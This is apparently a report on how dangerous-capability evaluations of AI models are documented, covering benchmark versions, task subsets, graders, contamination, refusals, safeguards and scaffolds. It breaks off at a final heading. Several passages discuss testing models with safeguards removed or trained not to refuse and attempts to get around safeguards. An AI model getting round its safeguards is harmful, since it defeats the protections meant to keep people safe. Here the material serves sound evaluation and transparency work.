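Five of the documents set out specific fields or records. The table compares how they treat nine details that affect whether two scores are comparable.

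| Detail | STREAM | International Network | ISED | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark version | Which variant, and any changes to the designer's method | Exact version of the test and its code | Description of the dataset, including when its authors created it | Name only | Matches different names to one entry |
| Task subset | Tasks run, size of the full test and how testers chose | How testers divided the tasks, and why | Not specified | Not specified | Named parts of a benchmark |
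| Harness | Scoring method; environment for agent tests | Software and code version | How testers took the measurement | Not specified | Checked for agent tests |
| Scaffold | Yes | Out of scope | General description of the system | Prompting only | No separate check |
| Attempts | Sampling method and number of runs | Number per task, and how they combine into a score | Whether the test represents one try or many | Only through the metric | Only through the metric |
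| Budgets | For full credit only | Reasoning effort | Not specified | Not specified | Output length; limits for agent tests |
| Model variant | Version and safeguards | Version, provider and safeguards | Version and settings | Name only | Matches different names to one entry |
| Baseline | People, or a justified alternative | Suggested when choosing a test | Results of other models | Not specified | Part of the framework |
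| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Comparisons ignore chance variation |

None of the five fully covers all nine details. STREAM comes closest for a published model report, and the International Network is more precise about software and versions. Budgets get the weakest treatment overall, which is a serious gap for agent tests because a model with more tokens or time can try more approaches to a task.

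The International Network says it is an open question which details testers should prioritise when resources are limited. Anyone writing a mandatory minimum list would have to answer it, because a regulator could hardly demand every record that a well-funded institute might keep.

Ghosh and colleagues doubt that another form is the solution. They argue that checklists duplicate work testers have already done for model reports, and that few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past. Their website therefore collects what is already public and shows the gaps, without giving grades or a pass mark. The site has one field that relies on voluntary disclosure, for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and it was empty throughout. This supports their argument somewhat, but the evidence is weak because the site is new and developers may not know the field exists.

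The larger problem is that automatic collection can't recover a setting that nobody published. If Developer B never discloses that it allowed ten attempts per task, software can only flag the omission. A checklist is more useful before publication, when the team that ran the test still has the information. The two approaches work well together if developers publish their checklist entries in a machine-readable format, because they then have to write each detail only once.

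### How complete model reports were in spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three model reports: OpenAI's for o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's for Claude 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). They chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough detail to make grading worthwhile. Some other companies had published no model report for their main models, or very little about these tests. The results therefore describe the more transparent companies.

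Two authors independently graded most of the tests, recording the evidence and a short reason for each grade. Because of time constraints, only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed every report and resolved disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Finally, they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the grades.

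Reed and colleagues count 23 items in their summary. Sixteen of these were each met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven. STREAM's first five groups, which apply to each test separately, also contain 23 items. But one of the unmet items they name, on what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, comes from the sixth group, so it is unclear exactly which items they counted.

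The figure of 16 also combines the best entries from all three companies. Suppose three invented reports each supply a different five of 15 items. Together they cover all 15, though each one is only a third complete. The grades for individual tests give a better idea of what a reader would find:

- **OpenAI, o3.** The report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items (55%) for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 (36%) for a set of long written questions about biological risks.
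- **Anthropic, Claude 4.** Its best result was 11 of 23 (48%), for a group of biology research tasks.
- **Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro.** No test did better than 5 of 19 (26%).

These percentages overstate completeness because they count partly met items as fully met. They also show that completeness can vary within a single model report, which an average for each company would hide.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. A developer could copy the number of tasks or the human experts' scores from the paper that introduced a benchmark. Companies could also learn from one another, since each reported some details that the others left out, such as the confidence intervals and human scores for the virology test.

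The three reports also gave no example tasks from their chemical or biological tests. This matters most for private tests, because outsiders can't look the tasks up. The Claude 4 report, for instance, included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan several steps of a process, and a high score would be much more worrying if they required planning. Developers may fear that an example would help an attacker or end up in training data. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the sensitive parts, and point out that publishing one question carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

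None of the reports described elicitation in full, although many model reports give some basic information about it. Companies may have security or commercial reasons for withholding details, but the omission makes a low score hard to interpret.

The reports also didn't specify what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark without explaining how it would combine the results. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. They recommend registering an indicative set of results in advance, which a company could depart from if it learned something new.

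The exact counts warrant caution because all three graders had helped to write STREAM and acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable, although STREAM was written to minimise it. Consulting the companies made it less likely that the graders had missed a published detail, but it didn't test whether independent graders would have reached the same results. The absence of examples is a more reliable finding than the difference between 11 and 8 items, because it takes little judgement to see whether a report contains an example.

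All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit can't show whether the standard improved reporting. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating the audit on newer ones.

### Missing settings across thousands of published scores

Ghosh and colleagues examined a much larger set of results in less depth. Their website covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but the same settings affect their scores.

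For most tests, the website checks for only two settings needed to repeat a run: the temperature and the maximum output length. For agent tests, it also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The researchers examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits, so a reader comparing two agents' scores could not tell from these records whether one had a larger budget.

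The gap was wider when developers reported their own results. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the website had scores from both the developer and someone else. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, while the other entries gave 16.6% of them on average. The way the website collects results may explain part of this, because it takes in records from testing software, which can log settings automatically, as well as scores copied from public leaderboards.

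An empty field doesn't prove that a developer never published the setting, which might appear in a long model report. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps come from the public record and would appear on any website that used the same sources. That is plausible, but those sources may have missed details published elsewhere. A reader might find more than the software did, though few will search hundreds of pages for one number.

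The website also measures how well each benchmark is documented, using its own 28 fields, which are unrelated to STREAM's 28 items. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three complete fields. Scores were almost always present, but explanations of what a benchmark measures and how to interpret it were usually missing. This figure isn't comparable with the percentages from the STREAM audit, because Reed and colleagues read three detailed model reports closely, while Ghosh and colleagues used automatic records of benchmarks ranging from major to obscure. Still, both audits found that the details of how testers ran the model were among the weakest parts of reporting.

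Missing settings would matter less if different testers usually got the same score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result, so there was no second score to compare it with. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

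Some of those differences may be due to chance. The researchers applied the same threshold to benchmarks of every size. On a 40-task benchmark, a model that solved 28 tasks in one run and 31 in another would score 70% and 77.5%, which is enough to trigger the warning even if both testers used identical settings. A gap that size would be much harder to attribute to chance on a benchmark with thousands of tasks. Readers need the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the settings for each score to judge whether a difference is due to chance, but nearly all of the records lacked the settings.

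## Identifying the test: version, task subset and scoring

To compare two scores, a reader has to know which test each developer ran. The benchmark's name is rarely enough, because developers can use one name for different sets of tasks, answer formats or marking rules. The table gives proposed wording for six checklist items that would identify the test, with the kind of vague answer each should rule out. The hash in the first row is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if a single character of the file changes.

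| Item | Proposed wording | Answer it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and version | Give the benchmark's name, its release number or date, and a hash of the task file. List every change you made to the tasks. | "We ran Cybench." |
| Task subset | Give the number of tasks in the full release, the number you ran, and the score over each. Identify every task you left out, the reason, and whether you had already seen the model's result on it. | "We ran a representative subset." |
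| Answer format | State whether the model picks one choice, picks all the correct choices or writes its own answer. Give the number of choices. | "Multiple choice." |
| Scoring rule | State what earns full, partial and no credit on a task, and how you combine tasks into the published score. | "Accuracy." |
| Grader | State whether a person, a program or a model marked the answers, and which version. Give the number of answers that experts also marked, and how many of these the grader wrongly passed and wrongly failed. | "Agreement was high." |
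| Errors and contamination | List the tasks you know to be faulty, and give the score with and without them. Give the date the tasks became public, the date the training data ends, and the result of each check for leaked answers. | "We found no evidence of contamination." |

### Name and version

Designers correct mistakes and replace tasks, often without changing a benchmark's name. Suppose a designer removes ten faulty tasks from a benchmark of 50. A model that solved 30 of the remaining 40 and none of the faulty ones would score 60% on the original version and 75% on the corrected one, so readers need the version number to interpret either score.

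A small change to a benchmark matters more when it has few tasks. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, compares Muse Spark with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark. Muse Spark scored 0% on ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4 had scored 11% on an earlier version with 11 scenarios. That 11% is equivalent to solving about 1.2 scenarios. Even if the only change was the removal of one scenario, that scenario could have contributed almost all of GPT-5.4's score or none of it, so the model might score anywhere from 2% to 12% on the remaining ten. Meta disclosed the mismatch in a footnote and warned readers not to take the 11-point gap literally.

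Scores for the same model can also differ between two reports from the same company. In April, Meta's summary table listed scores of 46.2 for Muse Spark and 59.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a benchmark called BioDesign Tools. The summary table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, lists 39.2 and 62.4 for the same two models, widening the gap from 13 points to 23. Meta may have averaged over different tools, changed the scoring or run the models with other settings, but both tables give only the benchmark's name, so readers can't tell from the tables alone.

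Matching names automatically doesn't solve this. Ghosh and colleagues trace each score on their website through five levels: the benchmark's family, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part of it, and the metric. None of these is specifically for the benchmark's release, so the developer has to supply it. Writing "the latest version" isn't enough, because the phrase will refer to a different release in a year.

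### Which tasks the developer ran

Published results on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, differ in which tasks they cover and how they are scored. Meta ran all 40 tasks for Muse Spark and noted that Anthropic had run 37 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later ran 35 for Mythos Preview. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, treats 39 tasks as the full set because it uses the version in Inspect Evals, a library of tests from the UK's AISI. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a small cybersecurity model, gives results for 33 whole tasks and for 171 guided subtasks, which Cybench's designers made by splitting the 40 tasks into steps. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses all 40 tasks but counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

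| Source | Model | Tasks scored | What the score measures | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 40 | Success rate of a single attempt | 65.4% |
| Anthropic, in Meta's comparison | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | Success rate of a single attempt | 93.0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | 35 | Success rate of a single attempt | 100% |
| *CT0* | GPT-5.5 | 33 | Tasks solved in any of three attempts | 27 of 33 (82%) |
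| *CT0* | Its strongest reference model | 171 subtasks | Subtasks solved in one attempt | 56.1% |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | Code World Model | 40 | Tasks solved in any of ten attempts | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A reader who knows the number of tasks can work out how much the missing ones could change the score. Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks, the developer ran *r* of them, and the model solved *s*. The published score is *s*/*r*. The score on the full benchmark lies between *s*/*n*, if the model would have failed all the missing tasks, and (*s* + *n* − *r*)/*n*, if it would have solved them all. Developer B's published 80% becomes 70% if the five dropped tasks count as failures.

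By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.6's actual score of 93.0% on 37 tasks would be between 86.0% and 93.5% on all 40, so it leads Muse Spark whatever its results on the missing three. In July, Meta gave the newer Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 92.9%. If Meta again ran all 40 tasks, which of these two models scored higher would depend on Opus 4.6's results on the missing three.

Knowing the subset can also rule out an explanation for differing scores. Meta's July table lists GPT-5.5 at 100% on Cybench with single attempts, while *CT0* reports that it solved 27 of 33 tasks with three attempts each. If the run behind the 100% included those 33 tasks, the choice of tasks can't explain the difference, because the model solved all 33 in that run. The number of attempts can't explain it either, since extra attempts should only raise the score. Other possible causes include the scaffold, the budget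 and the grading.

### When a developer may drop a task

Some tasks should be removed because they are faulty. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that some tasks in NYU CTF Bench, another hacking benchmark, point to web addresses or internal networks that testers can't reach, some lack the configuration files for setting up the target system, and others are missing material needed to solve them. Every model fails an impossible task, so keeping it puts the maximum score below 100% and provides no information about the models.

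A developer that drops a task as faulty should be able to show the fault without referring to its own model's result, for instance by showing that the task designer's solution no longer works. It should also drop the task for every model in the comparison. Dropping a task because the model failed it inflates the score, much as switching outcomes after seeing the data makes a trial look better.

Anthropic's reason for running only 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks, "infrastructural constraints", falls somewhere in between. A developer can honestly lack the set-up to run some tasks, and this reason is unrelated to whether the tasks are sound. But the tasks that are hardest to host may also be the hardest to solve. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in every attempt, so its score on the full set must be at least 87.5%. Five missing tasks would leave much more doubt about a model in the middle of the range.

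Reporting both denominators lets readers use the result without accepting the reason for dropping tasks. If B writes "28 of the 35 tasks run; 28 of the 40 in the full release", a reader who thinks the five missing tasks were broken can use 80%, and one who doesn't can take 70% as the minimum. Publishing only the 80% overstates the capability of a model that would have failed the missing tasks, while publishing only the 70% would let a developer lower a worrying score by not running tasks its model could solve.

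The names of the missing tasks matter too, because readers can't tell from the count whether those tasks were easy or hard. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) names all 33 Cybench tasks in its test and shows which of four scaffolds solved each. An outsider who has run only 20 of those tasks can therefore calculate each scaffold's score on the same 20. If the tasks are private, a developer can publish code numbers instead of names.

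These bounds assume that removing one task leaves the others unchanged, which isn't always true. Anthropic tested whether models could write working attacks on Firefox, starting from a collection of known crashes. Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs in almost every successful attempt, so Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes those bugs had caused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on the reduced version. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had been recognising those two bugs as the best, failing to exploit them and neglecting the rest. When a model can choose among shared materials, evaluators can measure the effect of removing some of them only by running the test again.

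### Answer format and scoring rule

The Virology Capabilities Test shows that question format can hide progress between models. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on single-answer questions. In the format SecureBio recommends, where a model must select every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Random guessing succeeds far less often in the harder format. With five choices and one correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the model must find the exact set of correct choices, there are 31 possible answers (every combination except none), and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Eliminating some wrong choices also helps much less in this format, because the model must still judge every remaining one.

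A reader also could not have converted the original scores into the new ones, because o1's score fell by 24 points and o3's by 15, and no single correction fits both. The format may not account for all of the fall, because Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. A complete entry would therefore give both the variant and the format.

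OpenAI released the o3 report before SecureBio published its recommended method, so OpenAI could not have said that it was departing from that method. This is a reason to have developers state their format every time, not only when it differs from the recommended one. Meta's April table gives Muse Spark 49.7% and labels the test only "VCT". That score would be nearly six points above o3's if Meta used the harder format, or nine points below if it used the easier one.

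OpenAI handled a different change well in the same report. ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse, was originally multiple choice. OpenAI disclosed that it had its models write open answers instead, to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic". Reed and colleagues praise the clarity of this explanation. The change may well have improved the test, but the new scores were not directly comparable with multiple-choice results, including those of human experts.

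Open-ended questions may not always be harder than multiple-choice ones. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which scores on the two formats correlated poorly. They also mention test designers who found that models sometimes had more trouble picking all the correct choices than writing an answer, because good writing can hide gaps in knowledge.

The scoring rule can change the gap between two models even when their answers stay the same. In an invented example, each question has four statements to mark true or false, and the models judge each statement independently. One model judges 90% of statements correctly and the other 80%. If each correct judgement earns a quarter of a mark, the models score 90% and 80%. If a question earns a mark only when all four judgements are correct, they score 0.9^4, or 66%, and 0.8^4, or 41%. The gap grows from 10 points to 25, and a developer could truthfully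 report the scores under either rule as "accuracy".

Partial credit also makes an average score ambiguous when the grades represent very different outcomes. In Anthropic's Firefox test, a model earned 0.5 for crashing the program in a controlled way and 1 for running its own code. An average of 0.5 could mean that the model ran its own code in half its attempts or in none of them. Publishing the number of attempts at each grade removes the ambiguity and takes one extra line.

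Hacking tests scored on finding a hidden string leave less room for judgement, but they still need a scoring rule. *Beyond Success Rate* describes a check that ignores capitalisation, accepts a partial text match and allows up to three submissions per attempt. A program that required an exact match on the first submission could fail some attempts that this check would pass.

### The grader

Anthropic found that its Cybench grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong. It corrected the scores and warned in the Mythos Preview system card that they might not match figures it had published earlier. Developers shouldn't assume that automatic grading is correct, even when it only checks for a hidden string. An entry for this item should identify the version of the grading code and, after a correction, give both the old and new scores.

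Written answers usually need a human or another model to mark them. If humans grade the answers, readers need to know the graders' qualifications, how many marked each answer, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how they resolved disagreements. If a model grades the answers, readers need to know which model it was, any extra training it had, and the grading prompt. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that model graders favour answers from their own model family, so a developer that uses its own model as the grader may publish an inflated score.

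The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. A high agreement rate can still hide errors in the automated scores. Suppose experts pass ten of 100 written plans for a laboratory procedure, while a model grader fails all 100. The developer could report 90% agreement, even though the grader missed every success and the published score would be 0% instead of 10%.

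Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance). If the experts fail 90% of plans and the grader fails all of them, observed agreement and agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9), or zero. STREAM accepts kappa and similar statistics for full credit, but for half marks on human grading a developer only has to state whether agreement was high. A mandatory item should require the number of wrong passes and wrong fails, because these show whether the grader's mistakes raised or lowered the score.

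### Known errors and contamination

Mistakes in the answer key usually lower a strong model's score. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that scores on several benchmarks level off well below 100%, which suggests such errors. One of these benchmarks is the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Meta's 2026 tables fit that pattern, with five models from three companies all scoring between 88% and 91% on the biology questions. The differences between these scores may be a poor guide to which model knows more. A developer that has found faulty questions could resolve this by publishing the score without them.

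Contamination usually raises scores, because a model may remember an answer from its training data instead of working it out. Meta's staff read through attempts at MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions in some of them. Those two models had scored 52.0 and 40.7, compared with 15.8 for Muse Spark. Recalled solutions may explain part of the gap, but measuring how much would require rescoring the affected competitions.

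A developer that never looked for contamination can truthfully write "We found no evidence of contamination." Developers should therefore report when the tasks became public and when the training data ends, which at least shows whether a leak was possible, and then describe what they checked. Reading transcripts, as Meta did, can catch a model that recites a known solution but will miss one that uses the solution without revealing it.

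### Private benchmarks

A developer that keeps its tasks private can still report their number and format, the scoring rule and the grader's error rates, so readers lose only the chance to inspect the tasks.

One redacted example can restore some of the information lost when a report withholds its questions. McCaslin and colleagues give a model entry for a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the genetic targets and the laboratory steps blacked out. The reader can still see that the question requires a complete protocol in four parts, that one of the removed passages ran to about 600 words, and that the question sits at the 54th percentile for difficulty. These details are enough to distinguish a test of planning from a quiz on facts. One example doesn't prove that the other questions are similar, and a developer could pick its most impressive or most harmless task. The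 example would be stronger evidence if an outside body chose it at random.

If a developer publishes the same hash of its test file with two model reports a year apart, readers know that it declared the same file both times. If the hash differs, they know that it declared a new version, even if the test's name hasn't changed. If the developer later shows the file to a regulator, the regulator can calculate the hash and confirm that it is the declared file. With a separate hash for each task, the developer can also show which of 40 private tasks it left out without revealing any of them.

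Reformatting a file changes its hash even if the questions stay the same, so the developer should settle on a layout before hashing. If a task is short enough to guess, someone can confirm a guess at its text by hashing it. The developer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random string to the task before hashing and keeping the string for later checks.

Someone independent has to see the tasks and the logs to check whether the questions are difficult, relevant and correctly marked, and whether the developer ran the hashed file, because the hash can't show any of this. When an outside body vouches for withheld details, as STREAM allows, its statement should include the hash of the file it inspected, the number of tasks in that file and the number the developer ran.

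## Identifying the system: model variant, harness and scaffold

Two developers can run the same tasks, score the answers the same way and still test very different systems. One might test the model it is about to release, with its safeguards on. The other might test an earlier checkpoint trained not to refuse, and give it tools and memory that the first model lacked. With six more checklist items, readers could tell which system produced a score.

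| Item | Proposed wording | Answer it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model variant | Give the checkpoint's name and date, and state whether it is the released model. If it isn't, describe the differences and estimate their effect on the score. | "A near-final version." |
| Safeguards and refusals | List the safeguards that were on, any training to stop the model refusing, and any attempts to get around safeguards. Give the number of refusals on each task, how you identified them and how you scored them. | "Safeguards were reduced." |
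| Harness | Give the name and version of the software and the service that ran the model. List any faults that ended or spoiled an attempt. | "Our internal platform." |
| Scaffold | Give the name and version. For a private scaffold, describe its control loop, tools, internet access and what the model can remember from earlier steps. | "Custom scaffold." |
| Prompts and settings | Give the prompts, with hazardous parts removed, and the reasoning setting and temperature. | "Standard settings." |
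| Tuning for the test | Describe any extra training and its data. Give the number of set-ups you tried, and state whether you tried them on the scored tasks. | "Custom fine-tuning." |

### The version tested

Developers often test a model before they finish training it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that earlier checkpoints are often less capable, so their scores can understate what the released model can do. Their sample entry for an invented model uses two sentences to give a date and time for each version and identify the one that matches the public release.

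A mismatch can also make the released model look better than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that critics had accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the public one. It also reported that OpenAI had raised the published ExploitBench score of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, using a reasoning level that it doesn't sell. Both scores could be accurate, but 5.5% better indicates what customers can do now. The higher score is more relevant if someone steals the model or OpenAI starts selling that level.

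When several companies host a model, its name isn't enough to identify the system tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that one host may compress a model's weights or limit how much text it can take in, which can materially change its capabilities.

### Safeguards and refusals

A model may fail a dangerous task because it can't do it or because it refuses to try. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three kinds of biology task. One was to disguise DNA sequences so they would pass DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, even though the researchers worded the prompt to hide its purpose. The older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused and scored 0.39 out of 1. If the researchers had counted refusals as failures, the three newer models would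 have scored zero and appeared less capable than the older one.

The researchers instead left refusals out of the average, which can also mislead. On another task, designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 but refused more than half the time. If refusals counted as failures, its score would be below 0.50, well under the 0.75 of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The perfect score may overstate Opus 4.6's capability if it refused the harder versions of the task, and a score below 0.50 probably understates it. Liu and colleagues publish the refusal rate for each model and task, so readers can see how much the treatment of refusals affects each score.

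Refusals aren't always obvious. Liu and colleagues counted as refusals both error messages from the company running the model and missing or partial answers in which the agent cited safety concerns. They used another model to find those answers in the transcripts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of six models on safety benchmarks, reports that a simple rule for spotting refusals would have changed the findings in four of five cases, sometimes reversing them.

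A low score with safeguards on doesn't show that the capability is absent, because a determined user may find a way around the safeguards. Someone who has the model's weights can also remove them with a little extra training, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. Even unlearning, which is meant to erase hazardous knowledge, may leave some of it recoverable. If testers tried to get around the safeguards, readers need to know how hard they tried, because an afternoon's attempt is weak evidence of what an attacker could manage in a month.

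Many developers therefore also test a variant trained not to refuse. This variant can score lower too, because the extra training may damage other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on o1, in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Chance may explain some of this difference, but the result is still a good reason to test both variants and publish the results for each task. If either variant reliably solves a task, the underlying model is probably capable of it.

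### What "custom scaffold" leaves out

Harness faults can lower a score without being visible in the total. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, describes 13 attempts that failed because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program than the grader used. The grader crashed after the agent rebuilt part of the software with its version.

The scaffold can make a much larger difference. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* tested one model, alias2-mini, with five scaffolds on the same 33 Cybench tasks. Each scaffold had one attempt per task and the same time limits.

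| Scaffold | How it works | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Repeated loop with free use of a command line | 15 (45.5%) |
| Codex | Similar loop, with less text in front of the model at each turn | 15 (45.5%) |
| Mistral Vibe | Minimal coding agent that prompts the model again as needed | 10 (30.3%) |
| GCAI | Short program with five tools and a limit of 300 turns | 10 (30.3%) |
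| CAI | Small set of tools, with limits of 100 turns and $10 | 7 (21.2%) |

A developer could describe any of these scaffolds as "custom", although the best solved more than twice as many tasks as the worst. That description would also omit how the scaffold was developed. For example, an automated process had repeatedly rewritten GCAI and kept the changes that improved its results on Cybench training tasks. Gains from this kind of tuning may not carry over to real attacks.

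The 24-percentage-point gap isn't a general estimate of how much scaffolds matter. The researchers' company makes the model and some of the scaffolds, the turn and cost limits differed, and with only one attempt per task, chance could account for some of the gap. The researchers chose a mid-range model because a stronger one would have solved the easier tasks with any scaffold, which would have narrowed the differences.

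The total for a single scaffold understated what the model could do. Four of the scaffolds together solved 17 different tasks. GCAI solved two tasks that neither Claude Code nor Codex solved, each in under four minutes.

A disclosure as short as "Claude Code 2.1.87, with free use of the command line" is useful because readers can look up the rest. McCaslin and colleagues accept the name of an open-source scaffold in place of a description. A private scaffold needs a fuller entry because outsiders can't look it up.

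Internet access needs its own mention because an agent may use the web to learn a technique, as an attacker would, or to find the benchmark's answers, and either can affect its score. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, keeps web search off to protect its private tasks and declares any tools in public configuration files. For a test of dangerous capabilities, blocking only the pages that contain answers may be more realistic than blocking the whole web.

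### How much scaffolds matter

Some scaffold changes have little effect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports a joint exercise in which the International Network tested two unnamed models on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Neither changing the agent's prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. On Intercode, one model's success rate was 67.5% with the original prompt and about 62% with each of two more structured prompts.

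These changes were mild, though. When the researchers removed the tool for running Python, they left Python itself installed, and the models learned to run it from the command line. With this workaround, one model used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode and the other used 120 times as many, so the same change could have hurt performance more under a tight token limit.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three models with three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, but the model explained only 2.7%, because most of the explained variation came from some tasks being harder than others. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

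More elaborate scaffolds aren't necessarily better. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a minimal coding scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with three alternatives on four models. None of the alternatives clearly raised a model's score, and the score was clearly lower in five of the 12 comparisons.

Other studies report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that switching from a coding scaffold to a general-purpose one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so their ranking stayed the same. But a developer who used only the general-purpose scaffold to check whether either model could pass 40% would have wrongly concluded that neither could.

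Changing the scaffold can change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agreed on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on another, where higher values mean closer agreement, although the lower estimate is very uncertain. Evaluators can't assume in advance that a given scaffold won't affect the ranking, so a minimum checklist should include it.

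### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a general reasoning benchmark of puzzle games with unstated rules. It provides an unusually clear example of the same model scoring very differently in two set-ups, although it doesn't test dangerous capabilities. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize calls both harnesses, but the main difference is in the model's memory, which is part of the scaffold.

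OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained in July why memory matters so much. The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, a process it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

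The two headline scores for Astra also used different reasoning settings. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at "max" and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter at "high". With both at "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of 36 points. With both at "high", they were 54.8% and 99.9%, a gap of 45 points. Across reasoning settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness but were always at least 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. A reader therefore needs to know both the reasoning setting and how the scaffold handles memory.

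### A common set-up or the best one for each model

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings developers use in their own products, because these are closer to how people use the models. A common set-up makes it easier for a regulator to tell whether this year's models are better at hacking than last year's. But if the regulator wants to know whether a model could help an attacker, a scaffold that doesn't retain the model's plans will make the model look safer than it is.

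Under the International Network's rule, grading should always be the same, but whether prompts and settings should be uniform depends on the purpose of the test. This is sensible, but most dangerous-capability scores have two purposes. A developer uses them to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders use them to compare it with other models.

Using the same set-up for every model isn't neutral either, because a set-up that discards private reasoning disadvantages models trained to rely on it. The amount of work the scaffold does also matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scaffold that handled every critical step, so models of different ability tied. When the researchers left everything to the model, differences appeared, but some weak models may have failed only because they couldn't copy out the final data.

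Using the best set-up for each model avoids some of these problems, but the result then depends partly on the developer's effort. If Developer A's best score beats Developer B's, A may have a more capable model or a more persistent team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends roughly matching the effort of a motivated attacker, but acknowledges that there is "no clear boundary" because further improvement is always possible. A "best" score is therefore the highest that one team had reached by a certain date, and later work may exceed it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, argues that many earlier evaluations reported low capabilities that follow-up work far exceeded.

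### Reporting both scores

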